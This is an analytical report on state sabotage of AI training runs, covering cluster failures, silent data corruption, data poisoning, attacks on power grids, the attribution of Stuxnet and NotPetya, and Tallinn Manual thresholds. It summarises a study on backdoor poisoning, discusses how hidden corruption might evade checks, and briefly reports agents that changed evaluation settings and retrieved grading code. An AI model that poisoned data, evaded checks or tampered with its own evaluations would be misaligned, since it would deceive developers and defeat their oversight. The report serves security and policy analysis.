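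Larger clusters fail more often, because a fault in one machine can stop all the others. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) examines eleven months of records from two Meta research clusters. Jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. From this, the paper projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips and about 14 minutes for 131,072. The projection may be somewhat pessimistic, since Llama 3's training ran for longer between failures than it implies. Even if the true interval is twice as long, a job on 131,072 chips would stop about fifty times a day.

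Developers have responded by making recovery faster and more automatic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97 percent of its time on productive training. That cluster was smaller than Meta's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

This makes brief interruptions a poor way for a saboteur to slow a project. An attacker might well hide a few extra failures among hundreds of ordinary ones, but so few would hardly delay the project, and enough to delay it would visibly raise the failure rate. Developers also handle brief stops better than other kinds of trouble, because they could not train at this scale otherwise.

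### Hardware that miscalculates

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong answers without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is the closest natural equivalent to what fast16 did on purpose. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a paper from Google, reports a few such processor cores in every several thousand machines. In its 2023 technical report on Gemini, Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers looked for the faulty machines by testing idle hardware and replaying calculations to see whether the results matched. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 log to silent corruption, though it could count only the cases it detected.

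In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they miscalculated. They set up the runs so that only the miscalculations could make the results differ. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models' weights still drifted apart, and on some machines the training error suddenly jumped.

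Errors can change a model's final weights without making the model worse, since ordinary runs of the same design also end with different weights. Small random errors may therefore do little harm, while large ones tend to be noticed. This partly supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that sabotage could be mistaken for bad luck. Wrong calculations do sometimes go unnoticed in real clusters, but those may not hurt the model much.

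A deliberate error could be more damaging than a random one, because an attacker could make all the small errors push in the same direction. Fast16, for example, consistently lowered the pressure. There seems to be no public experiment on how far hidden errors of this kind could degrade a frontier model before its developer noticed. The methods companies use against faulty hardware would catch some of these errors, at least if the attacker had not also compromised the machines used for checking.

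### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Most experiments on it test backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The best-known recent experiment is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty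 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The result contradicts a common assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

This result is worrying for anyone who uses the models. But a narrow backdoor, like the subversion that Banerjee and Aarne describe, does little for a government that wants to stop a model from being built, because the training run still finishes on time. Even the gibberish in the experiment appeared only after the trigger phrase, so it would not have slowed the research that the model was meant to speed up.

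A backdoor might still cause delay if the developer found it. Engineers would want to know what else the attacker had changed, and a cautious company might retrain from an earlier checkpoint or hold back the release. A government in a race might patch the fault and continue. An attacker would probably have to corrupt far more than 250 documents to make a model worse at everything, because the model would still learn ordinary skills from the clean data. The experiment did not test this, and standard tests would probably reveal such a general loss of ability.

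### What an attack would cost a 90-day run

How much an attack delays a training run depends mainly on how long the developer takes to notice it and which checkpoints the developer has kept. Suppose a run should last 90 days, or 2,160 hours, and the developer saves a checkpoint every hour.

| Event | Time lost | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster stops for six hours | About 7 hours | 0.3% |
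| Engineers find corruption after 20 days and have a clean checkpoint from before it began | Up to 20 days | 22% |
| The same corruption starts on day 30, and no clean checkpoint survives | 50 days | 56% |
| The attack destroys chips that the run cannot do without, and replacing them takes 60 days | 60 days | 67% |

In the first case, the developer loses the six hours plus at most one hour of work done since the last checkpoint. To delay the run by 30 days, an attacker would have to cause about a hundred such stops, or nearly one a day. Any developer would notice that and would probably find the cause long before the hundredth stop.

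Gradual corruption wastes much more training time because the developer may have to discard all the work done since the corruption began. If it starts on day 30 and engineers discover it on day 50, they can return to the checkpoint from day 30 and finish on day 110, plus however long they need to find and remove the cause. If they had discovered it after two days, they would have lost two days. If the damage is slight, the developer may not have to discard all of the work.

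Old checkpoints are therefore worth keeping, but each checkpoint of a large model can take up several terabytes, and developers tend to delete many of them. Keeping a copy from every day or two would limit the extra loss, provided the attacker could not reach those copies. A developer with no clean copy has to restart training from the beginning.

In the worst case for the developer, the corruption stays hidden until the run is over. Trouble that lasted as long as the former ByteDance colleagues allege would outlast a 90-day run. The developer would then discover from its final tests that the model was poor, and might have to repeat all 90 days. But damage slight enough to stay hidden that long might not make the model useless, and the attacker would have to corrupt the next run too.

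The sixty days for replacing destroyed chips is an assumption. A company with a large order already on its way might need only a week or two, while one under export controls might wait many months. Either way, the run could then resume from its last checkpoint.

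## Attacks on power grids and what they would do to a data center

A saboteur who can't get into a training cluster's computers might try to cut off its electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues list nearby power plants among the targets of an overt cyberattack. States have much more experience attacking grids than AI projects. Russian hackers have blacked out parts of Ukraine three times, and in December 2025 hackers damaged equipment at more than 30 Polish energy sites. But no blackout caused by hacking alone is known to have lasted longer than about six hours. A data center with good backup power could keep running for that long, though Microsoft has built at least one very large AI site without backup power for its chips.

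### Three blackouts in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand. Some areas probably waited less, since LMU's lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), give a range of one to six hours. The hackers may have entered the companies' networks as early as May 2014, 19 months before the attack.

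The companies took much longer to recover fully. The hackers had ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, and engineers were still running the substations by hand two months later. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, say in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies lost automation for almost a year. They attribute the six-hour recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually, and they think people often misread it as a success for cyber defense. A more automated company with fewer field engineers might have needed longer.

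In December 2016 hackers attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) notes that the US government attributed this attack and one the year before to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The 2016 blackout lasted just over an hour and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database of cyber incidents. This time the malware worked automatically, and Lee and Conway estimate that it could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in the earlier attack.

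The hackers probably wanted to do more than cut the power for an hour. They also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault could damage it. Dragos, the security company Lee runs, argues that the blackout was only a first step towards an attack on the relays. If the relays had been disabled when operators restored power, a fault could have damaged equipment that is much harder to replace than a computer. The attempt failed, partly because the hackers had made programming errors.

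In April 2022, Ukraine stopped another attack, which affected nine substations. On October 10, 2022, Sandworm, a GRU hacking group, caused a third blackout. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the group may have developed the method in as little as two months. The blackout coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes, including some on the city that lost power.

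This makes its effects hard to measure. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, said his team could not separate this outage from the others and had no specific figure for how long it lasted (*Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes*, The Record, 2023). Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* describes the outage only as short. Mandiant has not published the number of customers affected.

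### The Polish attacks and the Caracas blackout

On December 29, 2025, in cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. No customers lost electricity or heat, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. At the farms, the hackers destroyed control equipment and cut communication with the grid operator, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. At the heating plant, ordinary security software blocked malware that would have erased the plant's data.

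The hackers had enough access at the farms that they might have stopped generation too. But CERT Polska found that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had gone offline at once. Intruders had also been inside the heating plant's network between March and July, though investigators could not confirm that they were the same people. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that some security companies call Berserk Bear. The group had a strong interest in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly tied it to destructive attacks before.

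CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The hackers did shut down a steam turbine there. The operators responded quickly, the outage was short and the residents kept their heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in.

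The evidence on Caracas is much less clear. Parts of the city lost power on January 3, 2026, during the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Donald Trump said that the United States had turned off the lights through "a certain expertise", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff mentioned Cyber Command's support. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and security experts thought the blackouts had several signs of a military cyber operation.

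But videos and photographs from Caracas show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three substations. Experts who reviewed them for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) said this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop the blackout was never widespread. Power came back within minutes in a few places, which would fit a cyberattack, but took a couple of hours in others, which fits physical damage better. There seems to be no public count of affected customers.

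As of February 2026, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that hackers cut the power in Caracas. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defense institute RUSI, notes that Cyber Command may have contributed reconnaissance, disruption or both. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director has since credited cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro. That is espionage, so the Caracas blackout can't yet count as a case of successful cyber sabotage.

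Even if hackers contributed to the blackout, they had help from aircraft and gunfire. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that planners probably needed months to find the cyber targets but only days to prepare the physical ones. He also called the Venezuelan grid an easy target because it was old, underfunded and poorly defended. The grid supplying a frontier AI project would probably be harder to attack.

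### Whether a blackout would stop training

Many data centers have two layers of backup power. A bank of batteries, called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), takes over almost instantly and usually lasts for some minutes. This gives the second layer, diesel generators, time to start, and they can run for as long as they have fuel. A cluster with both would probably have kept training through any of the three Ukrainian blackouts, provided the generators could power the cooling as well as the chips.

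Backup power on this scale is expensive, and a training cluster needs it less than a hospital or a bank does, because checkpoints preserve most of the work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that a reliable grid connection lets its Fairwater site in Atlanta do without on-site generators and UPS systems for the AI chips, which saves money and construction time. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 321 megawatts and has the computing power of 374,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft's statement covers only the AI chips, so the storage that holds the checkpoints may well have backup.

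Microsoft says the Atlanta site can have power 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. A six-hour blackout would last nearly seven times as long and stop every chip at once. But with hourly checkpoints, the developer would lose only about seven hours of training, plus the time it took to restart the chips and the cooling. Microsoft left out the backup, which suggests that it considers such losses tolerable.

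Other developers generate some of their own electricity, often because the local grid can't supply enough soon enough. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in gas turbines for its Colossus cluster in Memphis. A cluster that could run entirely on its own turbines would keep running through a blackout on the public grid, unless the blackout also cut off its gas. However, a hacker might attack the gas plant's own control systems, as happened with the steam turbine in Poland.

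Attackers can also target backup systems. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 scheduled UPS systems at the electricity companies to switch off, which disrupted data centers and telephones just when the staff needed them. Someone attacking an AI developer could try to disable both its main and backup power. This would require access to two separately run organizations at the same time, and generators that staff can start by hand would limit the damage.

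### The cost of broken transformers

Large power transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it for local use. Manufacturers generally build them to order, so a replacement can take many months to arrive, and sometimes more than a year. A large data center draws its power through several of them. If an attacker destroyed these and the owner had no spares, a cluster that relied on the grid could be offline for longer than a typical training run.

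| Power supply | Six-hour blackout | Months without the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | Training stops at once and resumes from the last checkpoint | Training stops until engineers restore power or the developer moves the run elsewhere |
| Grid and batteries | Training stops within minutes, perhaps after saving a checkpoint | Same as above |
| Grid, batteries and diesel generators | Training continues | Training continues only if fuel keeps arriving |
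| On-site gas plant that can run without the grid | Training continues | Training continues if the gas supply holds |

Diesel is a poor way to power a data center for months without the grid. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 321 megawatts would take about 80,000 liters an hour, or more than two large tanker truckloads. But a government that thought it was in a race for superintelligence might pay for the fuel and give the cluster first claim on spare transformers.

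The war in Ukraine gives the best comparison between hacking a grid and bombing it. Russian missiles and drones damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory. The average household was without electricity for a total of five weeks between October 10 and the end of December 2022, according to figures the Congressional Research Service cites. Russia's cyberattacks caused only brief outages, and the Service concludes that they failed to permanently damage critical equipment.

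It attributes this to several causes, including Russian mistakes, Ukrainian experience, foreign help and some luck, so another attacker might do better. But no publicly known cyberattack appears to have destroyed a large transformer. Hackers have mostly broken computers and control devices, which companies can replace or work around. Stuxnet shows that malware can wear out machinery, so lasting damage to a grid is possible, but the 2016 attempt suggests that it is difficult even for experienced hackers.

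Repeated short blackouts would not be a practical alternative. Causing a month's delay would take about a hundred of them, and Russian hackers have managed three in Ukraine in more than a decade. An attacker might do better to strike once, when a delay of a few hours would matter most, but it's hard to think of such a moment in the training of an AI model.

A blackout caused by hacking is therefore a weak substitute for an air strike on a cluster's power supply. Physical attacks on transformers can cause outages long enough to stop a training run, but cyber sabotage is meant to avoid that kind of violence.

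### Harm to others on the same grid

A regional blackout might do less harm to the data center than to its neighbors, since few homes have generators. In Poland, the hackers tried to cut off heat to nearly half a million customers in winter. Even if such an attack were legal, it would be hard to reconcile with MIRI's draft agreement, which requires minimizing harm to civilians where practical. An attacker could spare most civilians by targeting only the substation that serves the data center, but that would require more precise intelligence and access.

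Even a brief disturbance can spread unexpectedly, because data centers protect themselves by disconnecting from the grid. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia made the voltage drop six times in quick succession. Each drop lasted less than a tenth of a second, Power Magazine reports. Equipment at about 60 data center connections switched to backup power, cutting demand on the grid by roughly 1,500 megawatts. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) found that data centers accounted for all of the lost demand. The fault was not an attack, and the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of the data centers.

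Supply and demand on a power grid must stay balanced from moment to moment. When demand suddenly falls, voltage and frequency rise, and if they rise far enough, power plants and other equipment may shut down to protect themselves. When demand fell suddenly in 2024, the frequency rose slightly and took four minutes to settle, and operators had to take equipment out of service to lower the voltage. Most of the demand did not return for hours, because the backup systems at many data centers don't reconnect to the grid automatically after several faults in a short time, and staff had to switch them back by hand.

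The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, notes that grid operators had not anticipated the loss. NERC judged that the voltage never reached a dangerous level, so the title of DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* (2025) is more alarming than its contents justify. NERC was more concerned about the future. By December 2024, Dominion, the local utility, had contracts to supply data centers with 40 gigawatts, 88 percent more than in July.

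The problem has since grown. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 40 data centers in Virginia switched to backup at once when a power line malfunctioned in February 2025. Another line fault, on July 22, 2026, removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4 percent of the total for PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states. It was the largest such event PJM had ever seen. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, thinks the likely cause was how data centers respond to drops in voltage.

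PJM brought its system back within limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM is now considering stricter rules on how large users must "ride through" brief disturbances, meaning stay connected until they pass. These rules would reduce the danger to other customers. Without them, a saboteur who caused a fault near a group of data centers might set off a much larger disturbance than intended, while the data centers kept running on backup power.

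An attack on the power supply can also start inside the data center. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes an attack in which a paying customer manipulates the work of the data center's AI chips so that their power consumption rises and falls very quickly. These swings can destabilize the local power supply and then disrupt the data center's own computers. The risk is greatest where much of the electricity comes from sources such as solar panels, which connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters.

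Ji and colleagues tested the idea in simulations and on real AI chips and solar inverters. They found that the swings could strain a data center's power equipment and trigger its protective systems. Failures spread across a transmission network only in extreme simulated cases, so the research is weak evidence that anyone could black out a region this way.

This kind of grid attack is also poorly suited to stopping a rival's frontier model. It assumes that the attacker can rent chips in the data center, but a developer often has a large training cluster to itself. In that case, a foreign government would have to break into the cluster to control the chips' workload, and with that much access it could corrupt the training run directly.

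## Attribution and spillover in past operations

A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would want to avoid damaging anything else and, if its plan depended on secrecy, to avoid blame. Stuxnet did both for a while. It infected about 100,000 computers, but nobody seems to have reported broken machinery outside Natanz. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world within hours and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Officials took months or years to say publicly who was behind each attack. An attack on a training run could be even harder to attribute, because the victim would first have to work out whether anyone had attacked it.

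### How Stuxnet spread and who confirmed its origin

The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on June 17, 2010, about two years and seven months after its first known release. In July, Symantec began recording infected computers that contacted the attackers' servers, and by September 29 it had found about 100,000. Roughly 40,000 were outside Iran, and the infections reached more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because this method missed any computer without an internet connection.

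Accounts differ on how Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), American officials blamed a coding error that let it spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz, and then to the internet. Symantec's evidence suggests a different route. Each copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. If these were the contractors that Langner describes, the malware probably started outside Natanz and spread both into Natanz and elsewhere.

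Symantec had recovered only some of the copies, so its tracing is incomplete. But the officials also placed the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after Stuxnet became public, months later than the inspectors' figures indicate.

Stuxnet's makers needed it to copy itself to reach offline controllers, but they limited the harm by restricting its attack much more tightly than its spread. It altered a controller only if it found the right equipment attached. They also limited its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, network copying worked only within local networks, and the code was set to stop spreading after June 24, 2012. Most owners of infected computers only had to remove it.

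This precision also made the operation easier to attribute once analysts had the code, because few states had a motive to break centrifuges in Iran. But the code alone did not prove who wrote it. The first reported confirmation from officials came on June 1, 2012, almost two years after the discovery, when participants told *The New York Times* that the United States and Israel were responsible. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) links to a similar report in *The Washington Post*. These were leaks, and the American government did not formally admit responsibility.

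### How NotPetya spread so far

On June 27, 2017, Russian hackers released the NotPetya malware through hijacked update servers for M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by nearly everyone who files taxes in Ukraine. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) describes how it then spread automatically through each victim's network. It brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but no key existed that could recover the data.

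About 80 percent of the systems NotPetya affected were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. The malware entered the global network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, through a single computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed, and it halted work at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. It also reached Russia's state oil company, Rosneft.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that former Homeland Security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to WIRED. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical computer systems for about a week.

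Unlike Stuxnet, NotPetya destroyed data wherever it could spread, without first checking for a particular target. It entered through software that foreign companies in Ukraine also used. According to WIRED, the damage probably went beyond what even the hackers had intended.

The British government formally blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on February 15, 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the United States followed within hours. The CIA had reached the same conclusion by January, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. Meyer's *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018) reports that Russia denied responsibility and pointed to the infected Russian computers. American prosecutors did not charge individual officers until October 2020.

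### Technical, political and legal attribution

Technical attribution identifies the computers, tools and people behind an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame somebody, usually in public. Legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) treats only legal attribution as having normative weight under that law.

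A government can be sure who attacked it without saying so publicly. Axios notes that the White House used to name foreign attackers rarely, because doing so was risky and seemed to demand a response. Public attribution has since become more common. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examines 164 cases from four countries, 109 of them from the United States. In Canada's view, which CCDCOE reproduces, governments need not show their evidence.

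A state is legally responsible for what its own soldiers and intelligence officers do, and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a strict test for control. It ruled that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, even though it had funded, trained and armed them. To be responsible for their conduct in a particular operation, the United States would have needed effective control of that operation. A government that only gave money or tools to a gang that then attacked an AI training cluster might therefore not be responsible for the attack, though it could be breaking other rules. It would become responsible if it later adopted the attack as its own.

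International law sets no specific standard of proof for attribution. A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts considered countermeasures against the wrong state unlawful, even if the mistake was reasonable, as CCDCOE explains.

Investigators sometimes identify the right country but the wrong organization. In January 2022, hackers attacked Ukrainian government systems with destructive malware called WhisperGate and left messages suggesting that they were Polish. Security companies agreed that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack but differed over which unit. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) recounts that the security firm ESET named Sandworm, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts,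 with varying degrees of confidence. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged officers from a different unit.

Adamov and Carlsson then gave the technical evidence to eight standard classification programs, and five wrongly identified the attacker as Sandworm. So did ChatGPT, whose top five candidates did not include the correct group. ChatGPT did better with further training or extra threat intelligence, and Adamov and Carlsson conclude that properly tuned AI can solve the attribution problem. That seems premature, because they tested it on one attack and already knew the answer. Sandworm and the correct group are both Russian units, though, so confusing them would hardly matter to a government deciding whether to blame Russia.

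### Why a failed training run is hard to attribute

NotPetya's victims could see that something had destroyed their data, but a developer whose model turns out worse than expected might have no such evidence, and several very different causes can produce the same symptoms.

| Cause | Evidence for it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | The errors occur only on certain machines | Malware on those machines could do the same |
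| Software bug | The errors recur wherever the code runs | Somebody may have introduced the bug on purpose |
| Insider | The harmful change came from an employee's account | A hacker may have stolen the account, or a foreign state may have recruited the employee |
| Criminals | They demand money | NotPetya displayed a ransom demand too |
| Foreign state | The tools match those of a known group | Other attackers can copy or reuse them |

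Repeating a calculation on different machines can expose a bad chip, but it can't show whether a programming error was deliberate. Investigators have to find out who changed the code and why, and a spy may have the same access as a careless engineer. In the ByteDance case, the company suspected a particular intern and had its own records, yet he and his former colleagues still disagree about what he did.

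AI agents add another possible cause. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, five of its own agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that investigators of such incidents have to ask what happened before asking who did it. An agent's odd behavior might come from its own misaligned goals, from a person who has taken control of it, or from normal operation under unusual conditions.

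Saboteurs can exploit uncertainty about what caused a failure. One of Stuxnet's planners told *The New York Times* that they expected Iran to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

### Missed attacks and false accusations

If a developer mistakes an attack for an accident, it may replace some hardware, restart the run and leave the attacker's access in place. It may also release a model the attacker has damaged. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), which summarizes a workshop of legal and technical experts, warns that sabotage of AI systems could go unnoticed for long periods while people continue to rely on them. Fast16 remained unexplained for about two decades.

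Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for an accident, which could easily be the more common error if real attacks are rare. Suppose developers in one country have 1,000 serious faults, and a foreign state caused 10 of them. If investigators recognized 80 percent of the attacks but mistook 5 percent of the accidents for attacks, they would correctly identify 8 attacks and blame a foreign state for about 50 accidents. Only about one accusation in seven would be right. Even if they mistook just 1 percent of the accidents for attacks, they would make slightly more false accusations than true ones.

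These numbers are invented, and a government would presumably want strong evidence before accusing anyone. But with a stricter standard, it would miss more real attacks, and governments under pressure may accept weaker evidence than they should. Very few states would have both the ability and the motive to sabotage a frontier project, so suspicion would fall on the main rival almost immediately. If leaders already expected sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues think they should, they might mistake an ordinary hardware fault at a tense moment for an attack.

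### Spillover through shared software and cloud services

Besides harming others on the same power grid, an attack on a training cluster could spread in several ways, most simply by disrupting other users of the same site. Cloud companies group nearby data centers into regions, which share networks and management software, and rent them to hospitals, banks and government agencies as well as AI developers. The cluster's owner may also use some of its chips to run finished models for customers. Disabling the cooling or the management software could cut off all these users. A cluster built only for training would be a safer target, though it might still share a network or storage with other services.

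Shared software can spread an attack well beyond its target. Many AI developers use chips from the same few manufacturers, with the same firmware (the built-in software that operates a device), and much of the same open-source training code. An attacker who tampered with the firmware or code at its source could reach a well-guarded cluster through a routine update, as NotPetya reached its victims. The same update might go to hundreds of other organizations, including some in the attacker's own country.

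Recent thefts give some idea of how many organizations an attacker can reach through a single supplier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Because theft leaves the customers' systems running, these cases don't show how much damage sabotage would do.

A corrupted model could also pass on its faults. The Lieber Institute's workshop considered a poisoned model that writes code for other AI systems, and concluded that the source of the faults would become harder to trace at each step. The danger is mainly that the developer releases the model without noticing the sabotage.

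Finally, other attackers can reuse the code. Russian hackers adapted EternalBlue, apparently one of the National Security Agency tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, to help spread NotPetya. A state that attacked a training cluster might likewise reveal its methods to the victim and to anyone else who obtained a copy of the code, and its own AI companies could be among the next targets.

A careful attacker could reduce most of these risks. With direct access to the cluster, it might not need self-copying code. It could also make the attack depend on something unique to the target, such as the developer's own training software. But this would take detailed intelligence, and if investigators found the code, its narrow targeting would help them guess who sent it.

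### Whether AI makes attackers harder to identify

Analysts often recognize hacking groups by their habits, such as which tools they prefer and the order they use them in. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether AI could imitate those habits. Claude Opus 4.6 posed as five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups in 20 simulated attacks. Its early techniques were the same whichever group it was imitating. In the ten attacks on the easier of two networks, where it got much further, 55 to 80 percent of its techniques matched the imitated group's public profile.

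Balassone and colleagues conclude that this undermines attribution based on technique. The paper's lead authors work for a company that sells AI security products. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured how well the techniques matched, not whether experienced analysts would be fooled. The model also wrote no custom malware and did not try to erase its traces, so the test lacked much of the evidence investigators normally compare. Still, an attacker may now need little more than a public description of a group to stage a false flag that once took a skilled team.

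Anthropic reports that in real attacks, AI now lets individuals run operations that used to require a large team, so an attacker's skill is no longer a reliable clue to their identity. Anthropic still linked one AI-assisted campaign to Russian espionage, partly from its targets and its Russian-speaking operator. The hackers were using Anthropic's own model, which gave the company an unusual chance to examine what they did. Hackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no such records with an AI company.

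AI can help investigators too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that a well-supported attribution report takes weeks of expert work, and suggests that AI agents could produce many more at a fraction of the cost. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to favor defenders because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. Participants in the Lieber Institute's workshop instead thought that AI would make operations harder for victims to detect.

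On balance, AI seems to be making technical clues less trustworthy without making attackers anonymous. Governments can still use spies, intercepted messages and the attackers' mistakes. Journalists learned much about the unit behind WhisperGate from a server that Russian military intelligence had left unprotected. But such evidence often takes months or years to turn up, and a government whose most important training run had just failed might want an answer within days.

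## When disabling a training cluster is a use of force or an armed attack

Once a government has decided who sabotaged its AI project, its lawful responses depend on whether the sabotage was a use of force and whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. An armed attack would allow the government to use force in self-defense. Destroying thousands of AI chips would almost certainly be a use of force and might well be an armed attack, while cutting a cluster's power for six hours would probably be neither. The *Tallinn Manual*, the usual starting point for these judgments, is not legally binding.

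### Who wrote the Tallinn Manual

In 2007, hackers operating mostly from Russian territory attacked Estonian computer networks, and government lawyers could not readily say whether this was a use of force. In 2009, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Estonia's capital, Tallinn, invited an independent group of experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, directed the work and describes the invitation in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*.

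The group published its first edition in 2013 and concentrated on the gravest operations. A second group of nineteen experts, again under Schmitt, published *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in 2017 and added the law on more ordinary incidents. It kept the earlier rules on force and self-defense, and their commentary, without substantive change.

According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, both editions give only their authors' opinions, not the views of NATO, the center or any state. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013), "States make law, not scholars." But governments tend to rely on the manual when they set out their own views, according to Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), a survey of official positions on when states may resort to force.

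A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation since 2021. CCDCOE asked experts around the world to suggest changes in light of what states have said and done since 2017, and the University of Reading announced that Schmitt would direct the project again. The new edition had apparently not appeared by December 2026, so the 2017 edition is still current.

### The tests for force and armed attack

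Under Rule 69 of the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. Rule 71 allows a state to defend itself against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. Whether an operation does so also depends on its scale and effects.

The experts took the phrase "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The court used it to distinguish armed attacks from less grave uses of force, such as a "mere frontier incident", but hardly explained how grave an attack must be. The experts also applied the phrase to the lower threshold, for a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state has objected, and that NATO and the 55 members of the African Union have adopted the approach.

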